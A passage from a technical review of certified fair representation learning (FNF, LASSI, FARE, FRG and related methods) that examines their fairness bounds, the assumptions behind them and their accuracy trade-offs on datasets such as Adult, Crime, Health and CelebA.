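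The harder problem is that the density models, which Balunović and colleagues had to fit to data in their experiments, may be wrong. They prove that if each group's density estimate is within some total variation distance of the true density, the true Δ exceeds the calculated one by at most the sum of the two errors. The encoders do not amplify the errors, because an invertible transformation leaves total variation unchanged. If both estimates in the Adult experiment were off by 0.05, for example, the bound on Δ would rise from 0.22 to 0.32 and the adversary's limit from 61% to 66%. But they acknowledge that computing these errors is often intractable, so the producer usually doesn't know how much to add to the bound for it to hold for the true population.

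They therefore checked the bounds by training a network with two hidden layers of 50 units to attack each FNF model. The network's accuracy on real data stayed within the calculated bounds. Parikh and colleagues got similar results on five tabular datasets, where trained adversaries reached a balanced accuracy of 50% to 55% against bounds of 51% to 56%.

These checks are encouraging, but they have the same weakness as the tests that MaxEnt-ARL passed. Another adversary might exploit a region where the density model is wrong. The risk is probably greater with complex data. When Parikh and colleagues applied flows to chest X-rays, classifiers recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64 even at the strongest fairness setting.

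In *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025) warn that estimating the statistical distance directly can be extremely hard, and that errors may give a misleading picture of fairness. The dependence on a density model is also the main objection that motivated FARE, a later method that Balunović co-developed.

In their ethics statement, Balunović and colleagues propose that data regulators set rules for density estimation, which others, such as industrial partners, could then carry out. Someone would then be accountable for the estimate, but it could still be wrong. The researchers also caution that the harms of poor density estimates remain largely unexplored, particularly for data with many features.

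### What the protection costs

On the Health data, where the sensitive attribute is whether a patient is over 60, FNF cut a classifier's demographic parity distance from 0.39 to 0.08 while accuracy fell by 3.9%. The Crime data, where the sensitive attribute is a community's racial composition, show a steeper trade-off:

| γ | Δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
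| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The first reduction in Δ, from 1.00 to 0.70, is free. The later ones are expensive because the groups have very different base rates, meaning the shares of each group with a positive label. In the Crime test set these are 74.9% and 16.3%. A classifier's rate of positive decisions in a group can differ from the base rate by no more than its error rate there. It follows that:

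error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ difference in base rates − parity distance

With perfect parity, the two error rates on Crime must add up to at least 58.6%, an average of 29%, however good the classifier is. With a parity distance of 0.23, the average must still be at least 18%. The actual error at γ = 0.90 was 31%, so the base rates do not explain all of it. Some outcomes are hard to predict regardless, and the encoders may also pair communities with different outcomes, as in the savings example, where the base rates required an average error of only 20% but the rank matching led to 30%.

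Some of the accuracy loss occurs before training, because Balunović and colleagues dropped most of the features to make the densities easier to estimate. On Crime, they kept 6 of the 128 attributes, and an ordinary network's accuracy fell only from 85.5% to 85.2%. On Health, it fell from 80.1% to 76.1%, and the 3.9% loss reported for Health is probably in addition to this drop. On Adult, by contrast, FNF's 84.43% matches an ordinary network's accuracy with the same reduced features.

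A small Δ also leaves other kinds of group unfairness possible. In the savings example, Δ is only 0.1, but among customers who would repay, the bank lends to 37.5% of group 0 and 75% of group 1. This contradicts Balunović and colleagues' description of Δ as also a bound on equalised odds. To bound equalised odds, the producer would have to measure the distance separately among people with the same outcome.

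Parikh and colleagues observed the problem in Dutch census data, after removing half the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them. FNF reduced the parity distance from 0.30 to 0.01, but the gap in equalised odds grew from 0.05 to 0.31. When they instead aligned the groups within each outcome, that gap fell to 0.03 and predictions stayed almost as good as before, but the parity distance was still 0.27. The regulator therefore has to decide which kind of group fairness it wants before the producer trains the encoders.

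### What invertibility allows and reveals

FNF's encoders are invertible, so they keep all the information in x and do not need the reconstruction loss that LCIFR used for transfer to new tasks. On Health, Balunović and colleagues trained encoders for one prediction task and reused them to predict patients' medical conditions. Δ fell from 0.99 to 0.31 for every task, since Δ does not depend on the label. Accuracy stayed at 73.8% for one condition and fell from 75.4% to 73.1% for another.

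Invertibility also helps with recourse, which means telling people what would have changed a decision. Balunović and his colleagues moved each rejected law school applicant's representation z towards the nearest accepted one and decoded the result. On average, non-white applicants would have needed 4.2 more points on the LSAT and a grade average 0.7 higher, while white applicants would have needed 7.7 more points and a grade average 0.6 higher.

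Even after training, FNF's data producer must know each person's group to choose the right encoder. A company that is not allowed to record its customers' race therefore could not use FNF to protect them from racial discrimination. Sinigaglia and colleagues object that requiring this information conflicts with privacy, and that training a separate flow for every group takes a lot of computation when there are many groups.

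Two people who differ only in their group can also receive different representations. In the savings example, high savers get code 1 in group 0 and code 3 in group 1, so a bank that lends to only one of these codes treats high savers differently depending on their group. An LCIFR certificate for a similarity rule that ignores group membership would exclude this.

FNF also does not make the data anonymous. Anyone who has the encoders and knows a person's group can recover x exactly from z. The bound still holds against someone who has the encoders but doesn't know the group, since the best adversary already knows both densities. But it covers only adversaries who see nothing about the person except z. If a bank has the encoders and learns from another source that a customer with code 3 has high savings, it knows the customer belongs to group 1.

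A second vector computed from the same record can cause a similar leak. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) took a language model that summarises hospital records and trained it to hide patients' recorded race in one of its internal vectors. Classifiers then predicted race from that vector little better than chance, but they still recovered it much more often from another vector of the same model. A producer that releases anything alongside z would have to compute the bound for everything the consumer receives.

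## Later methods for images and unknown populations

LCIFR relies on a similarity rule about the columns of a table, and FNF relies on knowing how the data are distributed in each group. Balunović later co-developed two methods that don't need these, LASSI for images and FARE for populations whose distribution is unknown. A third method, FRG, comes from other researchers and lets the user choose in advance how much unfairness to permit, though all three methods make new assumptions.

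### LASSI: which faces are similar

LCIFR's rules do not suit photographs, because a change of skin tone alters thousands of pixels, each by a different amount. In LASSI, Peychev and colleagues define similarity with a generative model, a network that can produce realistic images. They use Glow, a normalizing flow that can convert a photograph into a list of numbers, called its code u, and back.

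The regulator first finds the direction in which codes change with skin tone. One way is to average the codes of all training photographs labelled "pale skin", average the codes of the others, and subtract. If v is the difference, the people similar to someone with code u are those with the codes:

u + t·v, for every t from −1 to 1

These codes form a straight line segment, and decoding points along it gives paler and darker versions of the same face. Because Glow is invertible, one point on the segment decodes exactly to the original photograph. The encoder takes codes as its input. To train it, the producer samples ten points on each person's segment and reduces the distance between the original's representation and the farthest of the ten points' representations.

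The solvers behind LCIFR's certificates cannot handle networks of this size, so LASSI uses randomized smoothing, which works for any classifier. The consumer adds random noise to a representation many times and takes the classifier's most frequent answer. Shifting the representation slightly changes the mix of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. For a yes-or-no decision, suppose the winning answer has a probability of at least p, with p above ½. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer everywhere within the distance:

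r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable is below with probability p. With σ = 2.5 and p = 0.99, r is 2.5 × 2.33, or about 5.8.

The producer smooths the encoder in a similar way. It adds noise to t, encodes the resulting points, and represents the person by the centre of a small ball containing at least half of them. This gives a bound d on how far the centre can move along the whole segment. The bound serves the same purpose as LCIFR's latent radius, but it is a straight-line distance. The person gets a certificate if d is less than r.

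Both r and d come from random samples, so a certificate can be wrong. Peychev and colleagues allowed error probabilities of 0.1% for r and 1% for d, which gives each certificate a confidence of 98.9%. To check the certificates, they compared the decision for each original photograph with the decisions at the two ends of its segment, using 150 trained models and 312 test photographs. For eight of the models, one certified photograph got a different decision at an end. The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, so a company would have to use that model for its real decisions, and evaluating one photograph takes up to six seconds.

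The main experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The table lists percentages for a baseline without the fairness loss, then for LASSI.

| Task | Sensitive attribute | Certified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Pale skin | 0.6 → 98.0 | 86.3 → 85.9 |
| Smiling | Youth | 38.2 → 98.8 | 86.3 → 86.3 |
| Smiling | Pale skin, youth and blond hair | 0.0 → 86.5 | 86.2 → 85.5 |
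| Earrings | Heavy makeup | 20.5 → 98.7 | 81.6 → 82.3 |

A constant classifier would be right for only 52.6% of the photographs in the smiling task, so the high certification rates there do not come from one, unlike LCIFR's on the German credit data. In the earrings task, a constant classifier would be right 78.2% of the time, so the last row is less impressive. With larger images and the same settings, the certified share for pale skin and smiling was 70.6%.

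The rates also depend on how the regulator computes v. With the difference of averages, the baseline had certificates for 0.6% of people when the attribute was pale skin. Two other published ways of computing v gave 34.0% and 89.0% for the same task. Photographs labelled "pale skin" may also differ from the rest in other ways, which a difference of averages picks up too. The regulator's choice of v therefore determines who counts as similar, and it is harder for outsiders to inspect than a rule about columns.

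Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that Glow's segment may leave out images that a human observer would call similar. CelebA has no photographs of the same person with different skin tones, so they checked the method on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated objects for which every true alternative is available. The task was to name an object's colour regardless of its orientation, after training on data in which the two were correlated. LASSI certified 81.3% of the objects. The decision changed with the true orientation for 0.3% of the objects, and LASSI had certified none of these. This is good evidence that certificates computed with a generative model can hold for the true alternatives, but faces are much harder to model than simple shapes.

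### FARE: counting people in place of estimating densities

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, return to group fairness and set out five requirements for a practical certificate:

- It holds with high probability for the sample the producer actually has, not just on average over possible samples.
- It holds for a finite sample, not just in the limit of infinite data.
- It makes no assumptions about the distribution of the data.
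- It covers every classifier that a consumer might train.
- Experiments on real data show that it gives an informative bound, which for the parity distance means one below 1.

FNF fails the third requirement because the producer can limit the error of its density estimates only by making restrictive assumptions, for example about how smoothly the true density varies.

FARE avoids densities by using an encoder with a finite number of possible outputs. The encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into cells through a series of questions about their features. Everyone in a cell gets the same representation. In a six-cell tree trained on US census data, one cell contained everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. During training, the producer chooses questions that separate people with different outcomes but keep the two groups mixed.

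Suppose a tree has three cells and the two groups are equally large:

| Cell | Share of all people | Group 0 within the cell | Group 1 within the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 70% | 30% |

The best adversary guesses the larger group in each cell. Its accuracy is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.58, so no decision based on the cells can have a parity distance above 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16.

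In practice, the producer estimates the shares by counting people it did not use to train the tree, then replaces each share with an upper confidence limit. In this example, the limit is about 64% if 600 of 1,000 people in a cell belong to group 1, and about 77% if 30 of 50 do. The producer also allows for errors in the sizes of the groups and cells, and keeps the total probability of error to 5%.

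More cells preserve more information but leave fewer people in each, which loosens the bound. On Californian income data, raising the maximum number of cells from 3 to 50 increased accuracy from 78.6% to 80.5% in one setting. The observed parity distance rose from 0.029 to 0.049, while the certified bound rose from 0.067 to 0.191.

FARE itself assumes that the people in the sample are drawn independently from the population the certificate is meant to cover. If a bank uses last year's applicants as its sample and the population has since changed, it has no guarantee for this year's applicants.

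On the Health data, with age over 60 as the sensitive attribute, a classifier using one FARE representation had an accuracy of 79.3% and an observed parity distance of 26.2%, below the certified bound of 39.1%. Jovanović and colleagues then built 24 classifiers of various kinds on the same representation, half of them trained to be as unfair as possible, and all had parity distances below the bound.

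The bounds were looser when they reused representations for five new prediction tasks. For each task, they looked for the most accurate classifier with an observed parity distance of at most 0.20. The certified bounds for the representations these classifiers used ranged from 0.48 to 0.73. A bound of 0.73 gives little protection, because another consumer could still give positive decisions to 90% of one group and 17% of the other.

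The same experiment included FNF. At the 0.20 threshold, FARE was more accurate on three tasks, by 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points, and FNF on the other two, by 5.2 and 5.6. When Jovanović and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.05, FARE met it on all five tasks and FNF on only three. The thresholds apply to observed distances, so these results do not show which method has the tighter certificate. FARE was also much faster, taking 3 seconds on the Californian data without a graphics processor, compared with 19 minutes for FNF with one.

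### FRG: choosing the limit in advance

With FARE, the producer trains an encoder and then finds out what bound it can certify. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) reverse the order in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. The user of their method, FRG, first sets a limit on the parity distance, such as 0.08, and a confidence level, such as 90%. FRG then returns either an encoder or "No Solution Found".

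FRG sets aside part of the training data and uses the rest to train an encoder that seems likely to meet the limit. It then trains an adversary to predict the sensitive attribute from the representations. In the final test, it runs this adversary on the data it set aside and measures how much more often the adversary predicts "group 1" for one group than for the other. FRG then uses Student's t-test to compute an upper confidence bound on this difference. It returns the encoder if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it stops, because testing one candidate after another would eventually let an unfair encoder pass by luck.

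Luo and colleagues tested FRG on three datasets, training it 20 times on different samples for each limit. They set the confidence level at 90%, so up to 10% of the encoders could exceed the limit. FRG met this target, and it returned an encoder in at least 90% of the runs. But 20 runs are a rough test, because a method that actually failed 20% of the time would still show two or fewer failures in about a fifth of such experiments.

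FARE also kept observed unfairness within the limits, but Luo and colleagues criticise its certified bounds as loose, often several times the limit the user wanted. Part of this gap may arise because they chose FARE's settings by the parity distance observed on a validation task, while a producer who needed a low certified bound could choose settings for that instead. In Jovanović and colleagues' experiments, FARE certified a bound of 0.041 on the Californian data with an accuracy of 77.3%.

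The two bounds also differ in scope. FARE's applies to every possible classifier, whereas FRG's proof assumes that the adversary in the final test is the best possible one. In practice, that adversary is a network that FRG has trained, so a stronger one might find more unfairness than the bound allows, which is the problem FNF was built to solve. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the approximation. They considered theoretical bounds that need no trained adversary, but found them too loose to be useful. FNF was not among their six baselines, so the experiments do not show how FRG compares with it.

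### A comparison with FNF

Sinigaglia and colleagues compared their methods with FNF, which they called the state of the art in May 2025. One method trains a single encoder to give each group's representations the same bell-shaped distribution, and the other matches only the groups' means and variances. Neither method requires a person's group after training.

On the Adult dataset, the two methods predicted income with 85.01% and 85.02% accuracy, and new adversaries predicted sex with 56.64% and 57.47% accuracy. For FNF, accuracy was 84.43% for income and 59.56% for sex. Across four datasets, the first method matched or beat FNF's balance of accuracy and observed fairness.

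FNF still has the broader guarantee. The guarantee from Sinigaglia and colleagues covers only logistic regression, for which a producer can reliably find the best adversary. Suppose group 0's representations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while half of group 1 has the value −1 and half has 1. The means and variances match, so logistic regression cannot predict the group, but a more flexible classifier could separate the groups almost perfectly. The results therefore show that FNF gives up some accuracy or observed fairness in exchange for a bound on all adversaries, even though that bound depends on the density estimates.

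### Certifying fairness through training

In their August 2025 paper on individual fairness, Zhang and Sun instead start with a provably fair network and try to keep it fair during training, so that nobody has to check it afterwards. They count two people as similar if they differ only in a sensitive attribute.

The initial network has random weights close to zero, and existing verification software took 2 to 38 minutes, depending on the dataset, to prove it fair for every possible input. During training, the method sometimes replaces a person's recorded sex or race with another value at random. The replacement probability is chosen to make the attribute's influence on the network's updates cancel out on average.

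On six datasets, changing the sensitive attribute never changed the decision for anyone in the test set. Training on Adult took 122 seconds, compared with 497 for LCIFR. But the central theorem establishes only that an update is expected to preserve fairness, so a particular series of random replacements could still make the network unfair. Zhang and Sun describe the final networks as formally proven fair, but proving that would also require running the verification software on the trained networks. Deleting the sensitive attribute would achieve the same fairness more simply, as it would with LCIFR's Cat constraints.
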